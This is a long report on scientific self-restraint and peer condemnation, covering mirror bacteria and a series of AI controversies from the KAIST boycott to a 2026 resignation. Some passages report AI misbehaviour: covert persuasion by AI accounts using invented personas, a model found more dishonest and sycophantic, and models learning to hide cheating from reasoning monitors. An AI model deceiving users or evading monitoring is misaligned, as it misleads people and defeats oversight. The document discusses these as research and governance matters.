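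Adamala and colleagues warn against making mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet done. They accuse no one, and they say that most of them doubted the danger at first, so a reader who once liked the idea can change position without disgrace. They recommend banning research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and they say funders should refuse to pay for it. They would also prevent the creation of two precursors, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They want no new restrictions on separate mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, and they want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

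The signatories made a real but modest sacrifice. Some gave up a goal they had held for years, and Glass said he felt ill when he realised that two decades of his work might contribute to a catastrophe. But the goal was at least a decade away, and the exemptions cover nearly all of the signatories' day-to-day work. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the Venter Institute likewise supports preventing the creation of mirror bacteria while continuing work on mirror molecules.

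It is also too early to call the warning a success. Ireland reports that earlier projects have been scaled back or abandoned, and that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. BBC Science Focus also knew of no group trying to make them in July 2026. However, a laboratory that ignored the warning would not have succeeded yet, so the absence of mirror bacteria is weak evidence that the warning worked. Better evidence would be a record of what the groups funded in 2019 did with their money and staff after 2024.

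### The dispute over the mirror ribosome

Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones, and told Ornes that they were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Others point out that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms in nature. Immune systems can recognise both, so they might detect mirror bacteria.

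Scientists could test part of this disagreement safely by exposing immune cells to isolated mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that such experiments should not be hard. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

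The most detailed dissent comes from Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose own research could be restricted. Since 2016, he has been trying to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create anything that endangers health or the environment. But his group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and he says that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made natural parts. He argues that restricting basic research now would be like banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city.

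Zhu proposes to wait until somebody assembles that ordinary cell. He argues that governments would still have time to act then, because making a mirror version from scratch would be much harder. Whether his plan is safe depends on how much time would pass between the ordinary cell and the mirror one. Adamala and colleagues expect that a method for building an ordinary bacterium from wholly synthetic parts would also work for a mirror bacterium, as soon as chemists could make the mirror parts. Research like Zhu's supplies such parts, so progress on them before the ordinary cell is assembled would leave governments less time afterward.

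A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine far faster than chemists can. Adamala would still draw the line at making one, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. A living mirror cell is therefore a clear target, but researchers disagree about the steps well before it. The warning's signatories also differ in what they stress. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, joined three co-authors in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) to ask for a more nuanced public debate about precursors.

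### From a warning to rules

Private funders moved fastest. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced the same policy in November 2025. Government responses were weaker, and UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but in February 2026 Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed one. He thought that, at a minimum, research directly aimed at mirror life should be banned.

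According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological risks, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the WHO later published explanations of the danger. The American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said jointly that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. Their agreement matters because Chinese laboratories are among the leaders in mirror molecules. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties, which take a long time. The news site KZ24 reports that an international conference met in Singapore on 28 September.

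These measures are still mostly recommendations and funding policies, which a laboratory with its own money could ignore. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that any system of rules must expect some people to break it. Society can absorb a violation with most technologies, but it might not be able to with a self-replicating organism that nothing eats. Adamala and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring purchases of the mirror components of DNA and RNA, which would show who was trying to make mirror bacteria, so that oversight would not depend only on promises.

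The organisers of this debate may be repeating a fault of Asilomar. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose head signed the warning, asked the National Academies to hold a workshop and provides the secretariat for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment. It also helped to pay for a meeting where more than 125 people discussed governance "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur", according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The fund's backers include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had financed Esvelt's first inquiries. The warning may be entirely right, and those who wrote it have asked for counter-arguments, but scientists who depend on the same few funders may hesitate to offer them. Ornes observes that some may already be censoring themselves.

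### Conditions that favour restraint

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing, 2015 to 2018 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories able to do it | Yes, at first | No | Yes; nobody can yet |
| Little immediate profit | Yes, until about 1976 | No, given a large fertility industry | Yes |
| Insiders carry the message | Yes, and they stopped too | Yes, but they disagreed about later use | Yes, including people who had wanted to build them |
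| A clear line | Yes, two kinds of experiment | Yes for the act, no for when to allow it | Yes for the organism, no for its precursors |
| Another line of work | Safer experiments | Gene therapy that is not inherited | Mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells |

Three cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially as several tend to occur together. However, a rule is more likely to be broken when more laboratories are capable of breaking it. If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five laboratories and about 95% with 300. CRISPR is cheap and fertility clinics are common, so heritable editing was closer to the example with 300 laboratories, and near-universal disapproval could not prevent a first case. The calculation also explains why Adamala and colleagues want to keep each step towards mirror life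 expensive and difficult.

He Jiankui's experiment shows the risk of relying on clear limits or respected messengers. He knew exactly what his colleagues had asked people not to do, but he seems to have expected admiration for doing it, and the academies' talk of eventual trials gave him some reason to. Prohibiting something only for now encourages somebody to be the first to do it. The mirror-life warning creates no such incentive, and it allows for reconsideration only if compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

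Profit is probably the main influence on how long restraint lasts. The recombinant DNA pause came two years before Genentech was founded, and the rules loosened as an industry grew around the technique. Mirror bacteria have no comparable market, because chemists can make the useful molecules without them. If a mirror ribosome became the cheapest way to produce a valuable drug, many more laboratories would want one, and that demand would put pressure on the disputed part of the limits on research.

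Advanced AI meets few of these conditions. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, which helps, but those companies already earn billions from them. Some of their staff have voiced alarm, but few have stopped the work they warned about, as Berg's colleagues did. The term "capabilities research", like "gain-of-function research", is too broad to mark a clear line, though a ban on releasing models without a safety report would mark one.

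## AI projects and practices that other researchers condemned

Since 2018, AI researchers have boycotted a university over autonomous weapons, urged a publisher to reject a paper, and rebuked a rival company for releasing a model without a safety report. Nearly all of these campaigns targeted one project or practice rather than employment at AI companies in general, and in several cases the researchers got what they asked for. Other pressures were usually present too, so the exact timing of each change matters in judging whether the campaign caused it.

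### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and described AI weapons that search for and destroy targets without human control. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the centre's four main tasks included navigation for an unmanned submarine and a system for tracking objects.

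Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a boycott of KAIST by more than 50 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) accused the university of helping to accelerate an arms race. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that a research centre there would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The boycott affected the whole university, including people with no connection to the centre, but the president could end it by making that promise.

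Researchers announced a boycott of KAIST on 4 April 2018, and Taipei Times (2018) reported that the university replied within hours that it had no intention of developing "killer robots". The signatories had called off the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

It is less clear what KAIST gave up. If it had never planned to build autonomous weapons, as its president claimed, the boycott changed only its public statements. The signatories said they had already asked for the same assurance without receiving it, so the threat probably produced the promise. But nobody arranged to check whether KAIST kept it. Park reported that the university would continue its defence research with Hanwha, had removed the news of the centre's opening from its website, and now described Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm".

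KAIST and Hanwha continued to work together. KED Global's *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs* describes a centre that another Hanwha company opened at KAIST in 2023 to develop self-driving off-road military vehicles. This does not necessarily break the promise, because a vehicle can drive itself without choosing whom to shoot. Walsh had never objected to all military AI, and thought robots should clear minefields. His narrow demand was easier for KAIST to accept than a demand to end defence research, and it did not affect most of that research.

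Zhang and colleagues recount that over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse images. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract, but the department continued the work with other companies.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It called this an experiment in how the field might handle risky publications.

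OpenAI withheld a full model, suggesting that publishing it could be irresponsible, and many machine-learning researchers condemned the decision as irresponsible. Five years later, Jack Clark, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that some critics saw the decision as odd marketing and others as an offence against academic openness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy were mostly pleased.

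The critics wanted the full model, and OpenAI released it in November, after nine months and two intermediate versions in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps allowed time to study the risks and benefits of each version. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the previous version's. Other developers had also published larger models by then. These reasons seem enough to explain the release even if the criticism had no effect.

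OpenAI's example persuaded some developers to release their models in stages. In August 2019 the company named two teams that had done so, one of them at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size copy. But that month two recent graduates of Brown University published one, called OpenGPT-2. Clark came to suspect that OpenAI's caution had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. If so, the slow release provoked reactance, though researchers often copy impressive models for other reasons.

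Staged release also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) cites a case study that found that withholding the full model made it harder for independent researchers to evaluate. It also delayed useful applications. A doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours, and could have done so earlier if OpenAI had released everything at once.

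OpenAI could also achieve only a delay. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. He thought that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. A norm against releasing a particular model is therefore useful only for a short time, unless developers use that time to prepare for its successors.

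### Connor Leahy changes his mind

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project, and used free computing from Google. He thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the model, explained why at length, and invited anyone who disagreed to convince him. A week later he said he would keep the copy private.

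*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum discussion named after Leahy's second essay, quotes his account of what happened in between. Three OpenAI employees, including Clark, talked to him for an hour. He was grateful that they did not accuse him of anything, but he still intended to publish. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him not to, arguing that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers would need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

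Leahy was persuaded much more than shamed. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether courtesy was essential to persuading him. One predicted that he would have published the model out of spite if he had heard the same arguments as insults. Another replied that Leahy had answered plenty of snide comments on their merits, and that an hour with the friendly staff of a prestigious company had not been enough to change his mind. The courteous approach did work, but there is no way to know whether ruder criticism would have worked too.

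Leahy also gave up only some attention by keeping his copy private, and doing so protected nobody, because the copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He agreed that the gesture was symbolic. One participant thought that the failure might have been embarrassing and that refusing on principle to release the copy was a graceful way to avoid the embarrassment.

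Leahy did not turn against open publication, and he went on to found EleutherAI, which published large language models for anyone to download. The group began as a hobby project during the pandemic, according to Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. Leahy has since said that it would not release anything that advanced the most capable systems, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries because of the danger. He seems to have accepted a norm of considering the risks before publishing, which is less strict than secrecy but more durable than a decision about one file.

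### Predicting criminality from faces

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a graduate student had built software that could predict from a photograph whether someone was a criminal. In its press release, as quoted by Machine Learning Times, the university claimed the software did this with "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias", and said Springer Nature would publish the paper.

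The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter to the publisher, dated 22 June, calling such research unsound and racially biased. Criminal records depend partly on whom the police arrest and whom courts convict, so software trained on them reflects policing as well as crime. More than 2,200 people eventually signed the letter. International Business Times reported that the signatories wanted the paper to stay unpublished and all publishers to refuse similar studies.

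Springer Nature confirmed on Twitter that it would not publish the paper, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later cited the episode as a case of researchers putting pressure on a publisher. But Springer Nature said that an editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject the paper and had told its authors on 22 June. If that is right, the letter cannot have caused the decision. Earlier criticism might have contributed, because people had attacked the press release online in May and the university soon took it down.

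Nobody knows whether the signatories' larger demand, that publishers refuse all such research, had any effect. Even a fall in submissions would be hard to interpret, since the signatories raised technical objections as well as moral ones.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, released GPT-4chan, which he called "the most horrible model on the internet". The Gradient (2022) recounts how he trained GPT-J, a model from EleutherAI, on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and other hateful talk. His bots then posed as people and posted more than 30,000 messages there in a few days. He also put the model on Hugging Face's website for anyone to download.

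Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected on the day the video came out, and later said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Four days after her first complaint, Hugging Face restricted access to the model, and soon disabled the download completely. By then, people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere, much as the withdrawn face datasets stayed in circulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the 4chan posts "pretty bad and inappropriate", Fortune (2022) reported.

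The formal condemnation came only afterwards, on 21 June, when Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement that called Kilcher's deployment of the model irresponsible and deserving of censure. By early July, 360 people had signed it. Liang and Reich did not ask Kilcher to do anything. They hoped to establish a norm for releasing language models, which they thought the field lacked. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a mass letter against one independent researcher was "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

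A few early critics and Hugging Face, which controlled the download page, therefore brought about the removal. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and an employee later wrote that it should probably have asked him to wait until it could restrict access. A single private request at that point could have prevented most of the downloads.

Kilcher never conceded that he had done harm. He asked his critics for a concrete example, and told Fortune that the experiment had got people talking about the effects of bots. The Gradient found messages suggesting that he had partly expected the outrage, and his video became the fifth most popular on his channel. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. Public condemnation may reward someone who seeks attention more than it punishes them, and the first person to speak out may suffer more than the person they criticize.

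### Covert persuasion on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. Their AI accounts posted about 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Others tailored their arguments to a user's age, sex and politics, which software had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

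The forum's volunteer moderators made this public on 26 April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. They had asked the university to prevent publication and apologise. The university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning, but thought blocking the results would be disproportionate to the harm. Other academics then condemned the study, and one called it among the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief legal officer called it morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. Within days the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, and it promised stricter reviews of such studies.

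Peer disapproval may have helped persuade the researchers not to publish their four months of data, but pressure from Reddit's lawyers is at least as good an explanation, since the researchers had resisted the moderators' complaint until the case became public. The moderators pointed out that a better method was available, because OpenAI had measured persuasion with old posts from the same forum and had not experimented on anyone without their consent. Suggesting this alternative made their criticism more useful than a general attack on persuasion research, which could continue with willing participants.

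### Whether refused work disappears

Keeping research from being published may create the "black market" that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared, especially among companies. By 2016, for example, the Israeli start-up Faception was claiming that it could recognise terrorists from their faces. When such work isn't published, nobody outside the company can check its methods. Whittlestone and Ovadya add in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that secrecy could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies and countries.

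They also give the main reply, which is that even if another group will release the same thing later, a delay helps if people use the time to build defences. Software companies do this when a researcher tells them about a flaw before announcing it. Researchers can also vary what they release, when, and to whom, instead of publishing everything or nothing, and most already keep back some of their data or code for practical reasons.

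How good this reply is depends on the research. The Harrisburg software was valuable to a police force largely because scientists appeared to vouch for it, so refusing to publish the research removed much of the danger. But a capable language model works whether or not anyone vouches for it, so refusing to publish a paper about it does little unless the developer also keeps the model private.

Reviewing projects before they start would avoid part of the problem. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a scheme at Stanford that required applicants for certain AI grants to discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before receiving any money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Their answers may have been polite,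 since they were reporting to colleagues who had some say over their funding. Still, the panel could change a project while changes were easy to make, without disgracing anyone.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, took a milder approach and began requiring each paper to include a statement of its wider impact. It moved these questions into a checklist the following year. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported the requirement but warned that it could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote the statement only after finishing the work.

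### Rivals' criticism of xAI

Samuel Marks's complaint about Grok 4 is a rare case in which staff at one frontier company publicly condemned another's practice. Boaz Barak of OpenAI joined him, calling xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Barak resented moral attacks on people like himself, and he said in the same post that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers. Both men wanted xAI to publish its safety tests.

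xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, on 20 August. The card gave results on dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, on harmful requests and on deception. xAI also published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, so it had not merely answered one complaint and returned to its old habit.

The timing fits the view that criticism worked, but European regulation explains it equally well. The European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August, and two days earlier xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The company would soon have had to document its models for European regulators whatever its rivals thought. It had also promised transparency at the Seoul summit, so the critics may have sped up a document that xAI would have published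 anyway.

Publishing model cards did not make xAI's models behave well. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 was more dishonest and more inclined to flatter users than Grok 4. The backlash over the sexual images Grok generated began a few weeks after Grok 4.1's release.

### Grades for companies

Scorecards make this kind of criticism routine. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F for safety and xAI a D−. Both companies published frameworks for managing severe risks in February 2025, and both received a D that July. They had agreed at Seoul, months before the first grades, to publish such frameworks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, so the timing alone doesn't show that low grades shamed them into acting.

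The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which revealed information the companies had never published. The companies may have disclosed it more because they were asked than because they were embarrassed. By December 2025 the average had fallen to about 40. The researchers had made some of the questions harder, but the fall is also consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding that companies had weakened their safety commitments.

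Companies apparently respond to a scorecard when writing something down is enough to do so. A grade carries no penalty unless customers, investors or regulators use it, and a company ranked last of seven can point out that the top grade was only a C+.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deceit. If developers also train for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide those signs and keep cheating. Safety researchers have therefore framed this training as nearly taboo. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique", and in July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to keep reasoning open to monitoring.

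OpenAI has publicly adopted the norm. When it released its open models in August 2025, it said it had not directly trained their written reasoning to look acceptable. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that scored one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of one kind of training episode. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic's staff took the norm seriously enough to be embarrassed by a breach, and the error suggests that a company can break the norm without meaning to.

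Self-interest explains much of this restraint. Readable reasoning helps a company find faults in its own product, so developers already want most of what the norm requires. The norm will be harder to keep if readable reasoning becomes expensive. A company could also move some reasoning out of the text, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, without training on the text that remains. Outsiders cannot check compliance because they depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

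### Forgotten failures

These cases probably make condemnation look more effective than it is. People retell campaigns that ended in a withdrawn paper or a presidential apology, but a complaint that everyone ignored gives them little to write about. If critics made 40 complaints and 10 succeeded, but people remember nine of the successes and only three of the failures, condemnation will seem to have worked 75% of the time when it actually worked 25% of the time.

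In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge for access. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the protest as a sign of how strongly the field values openness. The journal still opened in January 2019 and continues to publish. Its owner could find other authors and reviewers, but KAIST could not replace the good opinion of the world's best-known AI researchers.

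The table includes that boycott. Its cost estimates are rough judgements, and the outcomes it lists followed the criticism but were not necessarily caused by it.

| Target | Specific demand | Cost of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST's military AI centre, 2018 | Promise not to build weapons without meaningful human control | Low; other defence research could continue | Promise within hours; boycott over in five days; work with Hanwha continued |
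| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | Free access for readers | High; subscription income | Journal opened as planned |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2, 2019 | Publish the full model | Low in money, but it meant giving up the experiment | Full release after nine months, on OpenAI's schedule |
| Leahy's copy of GPT-2, 2019 | Keep it private | Very low; the copy was weak | Agreed within a week |
| Paper on faces and criminality, 2020 | Do not publish it or similar studies | Low for the publisher, high for the authors | Paper rejected, reportedly before the letter; effect on similar studies unknown |
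| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Early critics wanted restricted access; the later statement made no demand | Low for Hugging Face | Access restricted in four days and then ended; copies remained |
| Zurich's Reddit study, 2025 | Apologise and do not publish | High for the researchers | Publication dropped within days of exposure, amid legal threats |
| xAI's release of Grok 4, 2025 | Publish safety tests | Low | Model card after six weeks, as European rules took effect |
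| Companies with low safety grades, from 2023 | Disclose more and manage risks better | Low for documents, high for slower releases | More documents at first; later retreat |
| Training on written reasoning, from 2025 | Do not do it | Low so far | Public commitment from OpenAI; a lapse admitted by Anthropic |

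## The labels "doomer" and "reckless" in the AI field

AI researchers have also faced stigma for warning about their own technology. For years colleagues treated talk of human-level AI as eccentric. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction are now called "doomers", while those who build the most capable systems are called "reckless" and "irresponsible". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that neither company he had worked for was acting responsibly, and critics promptly accused him of doomerism.

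### The reputation trap

After two periods of disappointment and lost funding, some computer scientists avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". John Markoff wrote in the New York Times in 2005 that they had feared looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) had an even worse reputation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, later told MIT Technology Review that anyone who talked about AGI in the early 2000s was on the lunatic fringe. When he helped start DeepMind in 2010, he said, people at conferences still rolled their eyes.

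The eye-rolling did not stop Legg, who had private investors and did not need a grant panel's approval. It may have kept other researchers away from the subject, but nobody counted how many. The stigma faded as AI systems improved, and by the early 2020s several rich companies were advertising AGI as their goal. Results and money seem to have done more than argument to make the term respectable.

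The philosopher Huw Price called this kind of problem a "reputation trap" in *The cold fusion horizon* (2015). His example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur at about room temperature, which lost all respectability after other laboratories failed to reproduce a famous 1989 experiment. A scientist who takes such an idea seriously loses standing, so careful scientists avoid it. That leaves the subject to people with little reputation to lose, and their involvement makes it look worse. Seismologists described much the same loop in earthquake prediction.

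Price helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and said then that people tended to regard the dangers of AI as a flaky concern. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argued that the trap is especially harmful when the disreputable idea is a warning. If each warning of catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of being right, a scientist who dismisses 100 of them will probably be right about 99 and may still have given terrible advice.

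Cold fusion is an awkward example for Price, because a bad reputation is often deserved. Google paid for a new search by about 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. Scientists cannot investigate everything, and reputation helps them decide what to ignore. Price's argument is strongest where investigating takes little effort and a wrong dismissal would do great harm.

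Fear of AI was never as marginal among researchers as cold fusion. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Fortune, 2026). In a later survey, from December 2024, the median answer to a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the people contacted for that survey responded, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Still, many researchers evidently held a view that few cared to state publicly. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that talk of extinction long remained outside "career-safe" political speech.

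### "Doomer" as an insult

The word "doomer" suggests that people who expect disaster are gloomy by nature, so listeners can ignore their reasons. It once referred mainly to people who feared extinction, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) used it for people who expect AI to destroy large numbers of jobs. The term "gain of function" widened in the same way, and in both cases people with quite different views have to answer for one another's views.

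The label has hurt even powerful people. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed "profound anger" at being called a doomer and denied that he wanted to control the industry. That October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Amodei replied with a statement that stressed how much the company and the Trump administration agreed on. He kept warning about AI, though, and in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. The attacks seem to have affected his tone more than his position.

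In the thread quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Coxon wrote that many other executives and senior researchers also "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's report of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the public has been hearing a milder version of what they believe, much as the psychologists in Clark and colleagues' survey kept quiet about conclusions they thought were true.

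Governments changed their vocabulary too. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

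Both institutes kept testing advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of the work that lost official support was on fairness and bias. In March 2025 WIRED reported that a new agreement for the American institute's research partners had dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The renamings are therefore poor evidence that ridicule of doomers stopped anyone from studying catastrophes. Officials kept much of that work under a less politically contentious name, just as NIH grant holders replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk".

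### Distraction or marketing

Some critics of extinction talk have reasons that deserve a better response than an insult. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that such fears distract people from "real risks with this technology", as Fortune (2023) reported. Gomez sells language models, so he had a commercial reason to want customers to worry less. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had no such interest, made a related argument in March 2023 that speculation about future superintelligence draws attention away from harms companies are already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

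Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines depicting AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about readers' attitudes, but it doesn't settle whether legislators or donors, whose time and money are limited, neglect one danger when they take up another.

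Other critics call the warnings a sales technique, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim that the warnings are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same testimony, recorded by openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

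Krueger's point about dates refutes the idea that companies invented the fear, but companies can still use it. Employees' sincerity is easier to defend. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had no Anthropic shares to promote.

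In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who studies language models, accepts that Coxon acted in good faith but considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. He worries more about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and about biological risks. He thinks that staff at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also argues that people who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly underestimate how much still depends on human decisions and scarce computing power. Unlike the label "doomer", these are objections to the forecast that someone could answer with evidence.

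### Coxon's charge

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Most researchers who had left with public warnings before him had worked on safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

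His complaint named no broken rule, unlike the one rivals had made about xAI's missing safety report. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared it would cut corners as the pressure grew. In his thread he said that OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic had grasped them but believed it must win because nobody else would act responsibly. By this reasoning, a company can be irresponsible simply by taking part in the race, however carefully it behaves.

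That makes the charge hard to answer, because Anthropic could not satisfy Coxon without changing its main business. In a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did suggest that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to use powerful internal models to speed up the development of their successors. This is a specific practice and a much clearer target than "capabilities research". But because the proposal depends on an agreement, each company can say it is waiting for the others.

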